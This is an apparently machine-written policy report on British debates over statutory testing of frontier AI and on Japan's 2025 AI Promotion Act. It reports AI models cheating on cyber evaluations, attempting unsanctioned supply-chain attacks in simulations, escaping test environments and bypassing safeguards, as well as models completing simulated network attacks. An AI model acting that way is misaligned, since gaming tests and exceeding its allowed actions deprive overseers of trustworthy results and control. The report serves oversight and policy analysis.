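The package includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The lab is separate from the institute, but a gift that large gives ministers a reason to avoid disputes with the two companies.

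### Results from 2025 and 2026

The AI Security Institute published its first broad account of its tests, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report drew on two years of evaluations. By then, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

By May 2026 the pace had increased. Testers reported that month that the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled in length every five months since late 2024, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. The newest models were well above that trend.

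In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a corporate network with stronger controls. Its designers did not plant a route for the attacker, so a model has to find one. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help.

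GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested for comparison, failed every time. Because all three faced the same network, this is good evidence that the range was hard and that the newer models were better.

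The result doesn't show that a member of the public could do the same to a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main reasons. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start. Still, the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, so an attacker who got round the safeguards could afford many attempts.

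In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, meaning that models sometimes got results in ways the testers did not intend. Testers can read the transcripts and correct for this, but a law that used such scores as a trigger would need a rule about which successes count.

The institute also found that models score higher when testers let them use more computing power during the test. A statute that based its threshold on test scores would therefore also have to specify how much computing power the test allows, or the same model could fall above or below the threshold depending on the test. Training compute has other faults as a threshold, but it doesn't depend on how long a test runs.

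### The legal effect of a bad result

The Zero Energy finding had no legal effect in Britain. It didn't oblige OpenAI to delay a release, add a safeguard, notify an official or submit its next model, and no British regulator has a power that such a finding would trigger. By the time the institute published, the public could already use GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on.

Other laws apply at a later stage. Someone who used the model to break into a real network would commit an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, but the offence would be the break-in itself. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers were taking through Parliament, would strengthen the duties of essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers and extend the rules to data centres. This would make the targets harder to attack but would not affect developers' release decisions.

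The finding had practical effects. The institute judged that it supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, which would otherwise have rested on the company's word. The National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The day before publication, Andy Burnham had quoted a letter from the institute to MPs as a reason for seeking international rules.

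Ministers had turned down opportunities to go further. Asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Her answer didn't address the few systems that the institute tests. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quoted Narayan's message to developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", which was a request with no legal force.

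### The case for testing by agreement

One argument for voluntary testing over a compute threshold is that the institute can study risks regardless of how much compute a model took to train. In October 2026 it published work on open protein models and on whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from a published paper. Such tools usually take far less compute to train than a large language model, so a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would probably miss them.

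The Institute can also change its methods without asking Parliament. A regulator that had to consult on every new test would have struggled to work as quickly. About eight months after a model first beat its small network, the Institute published a result on a much harder one. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

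The institute also moved quickly on Mythos Preview. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak told the paper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, told a standards conference that developers submitted models because they wanted to learn about problems in them (MLex). A company may well be more willing to show its unfinished work and the details of its defences to a helpful expert than to an official who could fine it.

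It is plausible that companies share more with the institute because testing is voluntary, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Bank supervisors see highly confidential material because the law entitles them to it, and banks still have reasons to cooperate. Companies may also give the institute access partly because they want to avoid a law. If so, the prospect of legislation partly explains the voluntary access, and that access could shrink once ministers rule a law out.

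### Refusals and unpublished results

The clearest recorded refusal came with the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Anthropic had not given the institute access beforehand, although similar American bodies had it. The Financial Times broke the story, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described it as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release evaluations. The model had relaxed safeguards and went only to approved partners. The limited release reduced the immediate risk to the public, but a government would particularly want to examine a capable model with relaxed safeguards.

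Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from pre-release testing worried officials in Whitehall and at the institute, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only days earlier and had received Mythos Preview in April, so this might have been a one-off decision, not a new policy. One refusal can't settle that, but it shows that a company with a long record of cooperation could withhold a frontier model without breaking any rule.

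The public does not know whether there were other refusals. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had provided early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models being tested (Hansard). Confidentiality may make companies more willing to share, but it also hides late access and refusals from Parliament, which therefore cannot judge whether voluntary testing works.

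The institute's published results have become more informative, but it still decides what to publish about each model. Its first results, in May 2024, identified the four models only by colour. The 2025 trends report gave aggregated results, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) noted, so readers couldn't use it to compare developers. In 2026 the institute often named the model and published unwelcome findings, including the one on supply-chain attacks. The Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, and tests of other companies' models are still to come.

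Future access may depend more on American policy than on any company's goodwill. Narayan told Reuters that Britain's access to models before release was "really, really unique" and that only the United States had the same, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. He also said he would look at regulation if it seemed a useful way to keep the public safe.

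RUSI, a London defence think tank, explains in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the American executive order of June 2026 provides for the US government to preview the most capable models before any other trusted partner. RUSI describes the preview as nominally voluntary, which is weaker than the compulsion Baroness Alexander described to the Lords. A classified threshold determines which models the preview covers.

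In October the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The wording suggests that the institute now needs the US government's cooperation as well as the developer's.

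## The British debate over statutory powers in November 2026

In November 2026 a committee of MPs called for statutory powers over frontier AI, and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that the world was nearing "a dangerous tipping point". The committee wanted the government to fill the gaps in British law and seek an international convention, while Burnham concentrated on principles for other countries to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

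### How the committee came to its report

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat members. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, wrote to Kanishka Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan replied that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before, and enclosed an article he had written for the Times.

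Anthropic's decision to withhold its newest model from the UK institute had also come up in the Commons. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised it with Burnham, and the Prime Minister acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI during the exchanges, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

On 13 October the committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned the institute and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The members agreed *Guardrails for growth* four weeks later and published it on 18 November. The report, the first of a longer inquiry, deals mainly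 with what the government should do at home in the short and medium term. The committee opened a separate call for evidence on a global convention.

The title responds to the growth argument that had helped delay Labour's bill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites an OECD estimate that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, and equates the top of that range to as much as £38 billion of extra output a year. By the same arithmetic, the bottom is worth about £12 billion. The committee argues that Britain will get the full benefit only if people and businesses trust AI, and that AI agents have damaged that trust by escaping test environments, entering government systems and bypassing safeguards.

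The link between trust and growth is plausible but loose. A firm choosing an AI tool probably cares about price and reliability at least as much as about whether an official saw the model before release, and the OECD range doesn't measure the effect of regulation. The committee also makes a more direct commercial argument, that Britain could export AI assurance, the service of testing and checking AI systems for others.

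### The ten gaps

The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety:

1. Nobody has defined acceptable harms or set risk thresholds.
2. Officials have no statutory power to gain access to models.
3. Developers' safety claims need no independent verification.
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release are insufficient.
5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
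6. Incident reporting is not mandatory.
7. Nobody has the power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards for irreversible releases are insufficient.
9. Liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The first item concerns who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the Seoul commitments each company decides for itself, but the committee wants the government, "accountable to Parliament", to decide. Britain has set such limits in other fields. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, treats a one in 10,000 annual risk of death as the most that an industrial site may normally impose on a member of the public. Engineers can compare a chemical plant with that figure because they have decades of records on how valves and tanks fail. Nobody has comparable records for frontier models, so an AI risk threshold would probably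 have to describe an ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, instead of a probability.

The committee complains that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor action when public and company safety assessments differ. A law granting a right of access would have to say whether testers get the model with its safeguards off, how long they have, who may see the results, and what happens to a company that refuses. Without a penalty for refusal, a statutory right would add little to the present arrangement.

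A company that loses personal data must normally tell the Information Commissioner within 72 hours, but no British law specifically requires a developer to report that a model has escaped from a test. Mandatory reporting would have to cover near misses to be of much use, since officials can learn how well containment works even from an escape that harms nobody. Developers would then have to judge which unusual behaviour counts as an incident. The definition would need to be broad enough to catch early signs, but a broad definition could overwhelm officials with reports of agents misreading their instructions.

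The power to stop a release would be the strongest of the ten. Britain has a precedent in workplace safety, where an inspector who finds a risk of serious injury can issue a prohibition notice that stops the work at once, and an appeal doesn't automatically lift it. An equivalent for AI could work at any time against a model that runs on its developer's servers, if the developer obeyed the order. Against an open model it would work only before publication, which is why the committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap. The committee is especially concerned about Chinese developers, whose open models are cheap and easy to adopt and could become embedded in the British economy.

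Whistleblower protection depends partly on what duties the law places on developers. British employment law protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, breaches of legal obligations and dangers to health or safety. An employee who reports that a laboratory has broken a voluntary promise would have to show a danger to health or safety or fit another category, because breaking the promise doesn't breach a legal obligation. Statutory duties on developers would therefore protect more disclosures by employees, as well as give officials more to enforce.

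### Which models a new law would cover

The committee's summary proposes "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm", which, as worded, would apply to every developer. The summary gives no compute figure, capability test or list of companies to determine whom a new law should cover. The committee thinks this duty may be needed alongside four other approaches: targeted laws against known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and international cooperation leading to a convention.

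The "risk thresholds" in the first gap would set how much danger is acceptable, whereas the European and Californian thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 identify models that deserve attention without measuring how dangerous they are. Parliament could define unacceptable risk carefully and still leave a company unsure whether it had to test its models for that risk.

A duty on all developers avoids that uncertainty in one sense, because it covers everyone. Health and safety law has worked this way since 1974. Every employer must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which requires much more of a refinery than of a bookshop. But the law still needs thresholds. Separate regulations on major accidents apply to sites that hold at least a listed quantity of a dangerous substance. For chlorine, the duties begin at 10 tonnes and become stricter at 25. Tonnage is a crude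 guide to danger, as training compute is, but both the owner and the inspector can check it.

A British AI law could combine the two in the same way, though given the ten gaps, it would probably need more than one trigger. Controls on training have to apply before a finished model exists to test, so their trigger must be something a company can know in advance, such as planned compute. A duty to produce safety evidence before release could depend on test results. Incident reporting can apply whenever an incident occurs, whatever the size of the model. The committee wants regulation to become more flexible as the technology changes, which would be easier if ministers or a regulator could adjust each figure without a new act.

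There is also the question of who would use the powers. The committee stresses that the institute "is not a regulator". It wants to protect and strengthen the institute's voluntary cooperation with companies and its access to talent. Those aims are a reason to give compulsory powers to a separate body, provided the law limited what the two could share. But a new regulator would need the same scarce testers and might hire them away from the institute.

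### The institute's letter

On 29 November the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. The institute published the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Its main passages appear in Self's report of the day's events, *Burnham* (2026).

The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this had sped up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only after it had begun. Such an acceleration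 includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

The warning is more cautious than some of the coverage of it. The directors did not claim that any company had achieved recursive self-improvement, and they were unsure how far the process would go. But if they are right about timing, a law triggered by a bad test result could take effect too late, and a law that applies only from release would not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. A compute threshold gives earlier notice, though it would also go out of date sooner if AI found better training methods.

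The case for a law had grown stronger under the Sunak government's 2024 conditions for legislation. The directors doubted that safety techniques would suffice for future systems, the committee had documented the missing legal powers, and Anthropic had shown that a company could decline to give access. But the conditions also required a targeted measure, and nobody can show that a measure is targeted without a rule on which models it covers. Labour had never adopted the conditions, and Burnham did not present his decision in those terms.

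### Burnham's statement of 30 November

The Liaison Committee, made up mainly of Commons select committee chairs, questions the Prime Minister on behalf of the House. Burnham first appeared before it on 30 November, three days after a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. He said that the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). Officials took services offline, and claimants could not make or update claims online. Regular payments continued, and there was no evidence at that point that the attackers had taken personal data.

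Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals. Organisations may have become better at spotting such attacks or more willing to report them, but that is unlikely to fully explain such a steep rise.

He then set out four "guardrails" on which he wanted international agreement:

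- People must keep control of AI, be able to tell when it is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI must be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories. That would go beyond the institute's usual practice, since experts on site could follow a model through training instead of seeing it shortly before launch. On the fourth principle, he said developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors, which is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights of the most capable models.

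Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report. The two overlap on incident reporting, independent verification and control. But Burnham treated these as subjects for agreement between governments, and his principles included nothing like the committee's proposals on liability or whistleblowers. The phrase "step in" might mean a government's power to halt a model or only a developer's ability to switch it off.

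The Prime Minister's Office also announced that Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, that the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and that Britain will use its presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The official account contains no promise of legislation on AI models. According to the account, Burnham "asked" the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

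The institute's standards could still help prepare for a law. If governments agree how to test for a dangerous ability, a later statute could refer to that test. The standards could also remain a voluntary benchmark, like the Seoul commitments. The timetable is uncertain too. Burnham will host the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, but Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought Burnham's plans could change dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. A compact would also need the agreement of the United States and China.

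### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover

The one bill that Burnham's office did promise to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, concerns the organisations that attackers target. It would cover essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. All of them would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face tougher fines for lax security.

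The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions exposed a gap in the bill, which did not cover government services. Ministers responded with an amendment that commits them only to review whether it should. Even if the review led to full coverage, the duties would fall on the department, not on the developers of the AI tools that the attackers used.

The bill would affect AI developers only indirectly. As introduced in November 2025, it applied to data centres with a rated IT load of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts for a centre that serves only its owner's business. It would therefore set a threshold for computing facilities, though Britain had none for the models trained in them. Operators of these data centres would have to protect their networks and report serious attacks, but they would not have to tell anyone how many operations a customer had used to train a model or what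 the model could do.

If an AI agent attacked a hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack, and officials might learn from the report which model was involved. But the bill would not require the model's developer to have tested it, to report earlier warning signs or to withdraw it. The business committee had said in October that it would assess the bill's protections against the evidence it heard about companies' safety testing and incident reporting. Its later finding that Britain lacks mandatory incident reporting suggests it did not think the bill was enough.

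In a Lords debate in June, one peer had already contrasted the government's willingness to legislate across sectors on cybersecurity with its hesitation over AI safety, according to Hansard. The peer attributed the hesitation partly to private companies developing AI, whereas government laboratories developed early nuclear technology. Cybersecurity law is easier to write in one respect, because hospitals and water companies are in Britain and ministers know who they are.

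### Campaigners, companies and the government's reply

Human rights and technology groups wanted a much wider law than either Burnham or the business committee had described. On 17 November they wrote to Burnham asking for an AI bill with mandatory obligations on everyone involved from development to use, an independent regulator, a ban on AI technologies fundamentally incompatible with human rights, and no exemptions that would weaken these protections. A compute threshold would suit these aims poorly, because a small system that sorts benefit claims or housing applications can discriminate against thousands of people even if it was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

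The Joint Committee on Human Rights had argued in September that responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. This principle is fair, but a company can't use it to tell before training whether it is covered.

The companies' position is harder to establish because much of the public account of it comes from Burnham. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before his appearance, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he told MPs that some people in the laboratories thought intervention was needed and were worried about the lack of guardrails. Those views support intervention in general but don't commit any company to accepting a British inspector or a stop order.

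Byrne noted that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would really follow the principles. Burnham answered that his proposals had come out of talks with the laboratories, the institute and other leaders. Companies sometimes have good reason to redact, since details of a safeguard can help people defeat it. But when a developer controls what an evaluator may publish, the public has to trust the developer not to redact details just because they are embarrassing.

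The government had not settled its position. In October, Breese said ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Ministers can now decide these questions in the new Cabinet committee, which the Prime Minister chairs.

The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in mid-January 2027. Ministers missed the 14 November deadline for their response to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, and the campaigners complained three days later that it had not appeared.

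## Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 and the reasons it sets no model threshold

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, while Britain was postponing its frontier bill. The Act covers AI of every kind and sets no special duties for the most powerful models. Most of it took effect when it was promulgated on 4 June. The chapters on the government's AI headquarters and national plan took effect on 1 September, according to AI CERTs, a training company.

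The drafters knew about compute thresholds. The expert report that led to the bill described the European and American figures. The experts also heard Microsoft argue for a similar rule in Japan, and they concluded that the question needed more study.

### What the Act contains

The government's English translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), has 28 articles. Article 1 gives the purpose as improving citizens' lives and developing the economy. Article 2 defines AI by function, as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, and includes no measure of size or ability. No later article divides AI into classes.

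The principles in Article 3 are mostly about promoting AI. Under them, Japan should keep the ability to develop AI, make its AI industries more competitive, and treat the technology as important to national security. One paragraph covers the risk that misuse could assist crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright, and calls for transparency and other necessary measures.

Article 7 applies to anyone who develops or provides products that use AI, or who uses AI in business in some other way, so a frontier laboratory and a shop with a chatbot have the same duties. They are to "endeavor" to use AI actively, and they "must cooperate" with measures that national and local governments take under the Act. FPF describes the second duty as one to "endeavor to cooperate", but the Act uses that softer wording for universities and research institutes. The Act contains no penalties, even for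 businesses that refuse to cooperate.

Article 16 gives the government its main means of dealing with harm. Officials are to collect information on AI in Japan and abroad, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. They can then give guidance and advice to developers, users and others. The article doesn't let them demand documents, enter premises or stop a release. FPF cites Japanese press reports that the government could name companies in serious cases. The Act doesn't mention naming, but the government's one-page summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, lists "announcement" to businesses and citizens among its measures.

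The Act mentions computing power only as a resource for the state to supply. Article 12 requires the government to expand large-scale computing facilities and share them with researchers and businesses. Article 13 requires it to write guidelines in line with international norms.

The AI Strategy Headquarters coordinates the government's AI policy. The Prime Minister chairs it and every other minister is a member. It can request documents from ministries and local governments and, where particularly necessary, ask anyone else for help. It also drafts the AI Basic Plan, which sets out the government's policies and takes effect by Cabinet decision. Ministers can revise the plan without going back to the Diet, but it creates no new duties for companies.

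The supplementary provisions require the government to review how the Act is working, taking account of international trends, and to make any changes it finds necessary, but they set no date for the review. When experts first discussed a law, one pointed to Japan's personal information act, which is reviewed every three years. The lack of a fixed date let ministers begin their review in October 2026, less than fourteen months after the whole Act took effect.

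*AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025), a conference paper by Keita Nakayama of Waseda University, describes the Act as meant both to respond to AI's risks and to promote its development and use. Far more of the Act's text is about promotion. Of the seven articles on basic measures, only Articles 13 and 16 are mainly about preventing harm.

### The 2024 proposal to designate large developers

In February 2024, four lawyers and a law professor from a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team published an outline of a much stricter law than the 2025 Act. They did so as volunteers, and the outline was not party policy. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (殿村, 岡田 and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the state designate developers of foundation models above a certain scale and with certain purposes.

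The outline did not settle how to measure a model's scale. Its examples were the number of parameters, the training data and whether the model was general-purpose. It did not include training compute, though it described the American order that used it. It also left open whether the government would choose the developers or wait for them to come forward, and whether the law would apply only to models used in services in Japan.

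Designated developers would have had seven duties, modelled on promises that American companies had made to the White House. These included testing models in high-risk areas, sharing risk information with the government and protecting unpublished weights. The law would have set out the duties in general terms and left companies or industry bodies to write the detailed standards. Developers would have reported regularly to the state or to a third party such as Japan's institute. Officials could have inspected premises, and developers that broke the rules could have faced fines or criminal penalties.

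The paper supports the proposal with two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for advanced AI, launches a frontier model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about its training data or security. In the other, a Western model causes serious trouble, and its developer answers first to regulators in Europe and America, who have legal powers. The Japanese government gets less information, and later.

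Article 16 allows Japan to ask questions in both situations, but it gives a foreign developer no legal reason to answer Japan before the EU. Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and Naoto Ikegai, who helped write the outline, also sat on the government's expert panels, which had 21 members in total. The government therefore knew about the stricter option when it chose a lighter law.

### Compute before the expert panels

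In July 2024 the government set up a study group under its AI Strategy Council, an advisory panel of academics, lawyers and business people, to consider whether Japan needed an AI law. The minutes of the first joint meeting on 2 August, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), record four principles from Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. AI rules should balance safety with innovation, adapt to fast change, fit with international norms and cover the government's own use of AI.

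The minutes of that day's closed discussion don't name speakers, but they record a member urging caution about regulating by FLOP values or singling out particular companies, because such rules depend on technical definitions. Other members worried more about having no rules, and one wanted at least a small, flexible legal basis so that Japan could act before it was too late. Another member thought that rules stricter than America's would remove the advantage of developing AI in Japan.

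Microsoft Japan argued for a threshold at a hearing on 12 September, according to the minutes published by AI制度研究会 (2024). Its representative proposed requiring developers of very risky models to notify the government. Because some developers would not do so, operators of computing infrastructure would need licences and would check that developers had notified the government. A compute threshold suited this scheme because an operator can tell that a customer has passed it without inspecting the model.

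A panel member asked whether developers could avoid regulation by staying below the compute threshold. Microsoft's representative conceded that the trend towards small language models might eventually make compute a poor measure, but recommended it for the time being because America and Europe used it. Microsoft had an interest in the answer because it is one of the largest cloud providers, and a licensing system can be a bigger burden on smaller rivals.

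Google favored regulating applications by risk and thought existing law could deal with AI's new dangers, with narrow additions where officials found gaps. The telecoms company NTT wanted guidelines first and binding rules only where harm had already shown a need. NTT's approach works for fraud, where cases are frequent and each does limited harm, but it works badly for rare catastrophes because the first case may be the one the law was meant to prevent.

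By the end of the hearing, one member thought the discussion was leaning towards rules for each industry and use, with some way to handle cases those rules didn't cover. Others doubted that guidelines alone had enough force.

### The open question in the interim report

The panels published a draft report on 26 December 2024 and adopted the final version, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February 2025. It described the EU's 10^25 threshold and the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's order, and noted that the order had just been revoked.

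The interim report that preceded the Act discussed regulating AI by scale in one sentence. It said that other countries used measures such as training compute or number of users, but that developers had produced highly capable AI that did not depend on scale, so Japan needed to examine which factors to consider. This postponed the decision on whether to use compute. The sentence was already in the December 2024 draft, before the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention to cheaper training in January 2025.

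The reasoning is sound, but it supports adding a capability test to a compute threshold as much as it supports having neither. It also doesn't apply to user numbers, which the report mentioned in the same sentence. An efficient model can have millions of users, and counting them would still show how widely a failure could spread.

The public consultation on the draft drew 4,557 comments, 4,217 of them from individuals. The published summary, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), shows that industry was divided on scale:

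- Google and the Japanese electronics company NEC opposed criteria based on scale or user numbers.
- Japan's AI Governance Association, an industry group, warned that rules based on model size could miss high-risk cases. It wanted any rule to consider use and the sensitivity of the training data.
- JEITA, the electronics industry association, wanted Japan to keep in step with other countries, including on compute.
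- Salesforce accepted compute as an important factor but not the only one, and expected the 10^25 figure to change.
- Meta complained that the draft didn't make clear which models a rule would cover, and wanted officials to justify any factor that other countries did not use.

The officials replied to each of these comments that they would bear it in mind in future policy. The case for matching other countries had also weakened during the consultation. Biden's order had been revoked and California's law was still months away, so Japan would have been matching only the EU.

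Officials were already drafting the bill before the consultation ended. 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）ご指摘事項とその対応について* (2025), a Cabinet Office paper dated 20 January, three days before the deadline for comments, shows them revising the wording of individual articles after an earlier round of review. One point was whether citizens should take an interest in AI or in the promotion of AI research. When the panels met to adopt the report, officials told them that the changes made after the consultation did not alter the report's substance, according to the minutes, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). The Cabinet approved the bill on 28 February, according to EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments* (2025).

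The bill followed the interim report closely in creating the headquarters, providing for guidelines and asking companies to cooperate with fact-finding, but it was vaguer about foreign companies. The report noted that they supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan, and suggested rules that clearly covered them. Article 7 of the bill says only "any person", which is broad enough to include a company abroad, but it doesn't explain how officials would deal with a foreign company that ignored them.

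### "Existing laws cover it"

The government's first reason for a light law was that Japan already had laws against most of the harms. A table in the interim report matched kinds of risk with existing statutes. Criminal and civil law covered deepfakes, product liability and vehicle safety law covered faulty machines, and the law on unauthorised access covered hacking. The report also gave real cases, including people who had used generative AI to write a computer virus or to create a fictitious woman and swindle victims. On this view, binding rules should come only where companies' own efforts were not enough.

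The table listed no law for the risk that people lose control of an AI with general human-level abilities. The December draft also listed none for harmful relationships between people and AI, with the example of a user driven to suicide. Officials added the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures to that row after a member of the public suggested it. That act sets out general policy on preventing suicide and does not regulate chatbots, so the entry makes the coverage look better than it is.

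The larger weakness, which Britain's reliance on existing law shares, is that none of the examples required a developer to test a general-purpose model before release. The report left the risk of AI helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to the ministries responsible for security, without specifying what they should require of developers. Even JEITA, which supported relying on existing law, thought any new law should concentrate on risks that existing law did not cover, such as loss of control.

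Many members of the public wanted more regulation. Individuals wrote that existing law and guidelines were failing to stop deepfakes and the unauthorised use of creative work, and asked for penalties. In an international survey cited in the report, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share among the 17 countries, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. The survey does not show which rules people wanted, and a compute threshold would do nothing about most deepfakes.

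### Speed and voluntary compliance

The government also argued that guidelines can keep up with technology better than statutes, and its record supports this. Two ministries published guidelines for AI businesses in April 2024, updated them in November and were aiming for another revision by the end of March 2025. The interim report acknowledged that penalties make rules more effective, but said lawmakers need time to define exactly what a penalty applies to. It also claimed that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule might make them hold back more than necessary.

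JEITA objected to the claim about compliance. It wrote that most of the generative AI used in Japan came from foreign companies, so the character of Japanese firms was the wrong starting point. According to the August 2024 minutes, one panel member had explained the guidelines to foreign companies, which turned to another subject when they heard that there was no penalty. The same member favoured restraint in making binding rules and said that major developers followed the guidelines anyway. But the member also thought Japan might need legal power to obtain information, and Article 16 doesn't provide that power.

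The argument about speed is a good reason not to write 10^25 into a statute that only the Diet can amend, but a weaker reason to have no trigger, because a law can leave the figure to a cabinet order or a technical standard. A panel member suggested doing this in August 2024, with a review every few years. In their outline, 殿村 and colleagues had also left the details to industry standards, and they cited Japan's law on digital platforms as a model. That law already used thresholds. Under it, the government designates large online marketplaces and app stores by the size of their business in Japan, and the companies report on how they meet general duties.

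*Norms in New Technological Domains* (Ichikawa 2025, CSIS) links Japan's preference for flexible, non-binding governance to its culture and society. Culture and society may explain why guidelines came first, but not the choice in 2025, when Japanese lawyers in the ruling party's working group had already proposed a stricter approach.

### Catching up and attracting developers

The official outline of the Act begins by stating that Japan "is lagging behind in AI development and use". According to government figures in the interim report, 9.1% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 56.3% in China, 46.3% in the United States and 39.8% in Britain. In business the share was 46.8%, against about 84% in China and the United States. FPF says Japan ranked twelfth worldwide for private AI investment.

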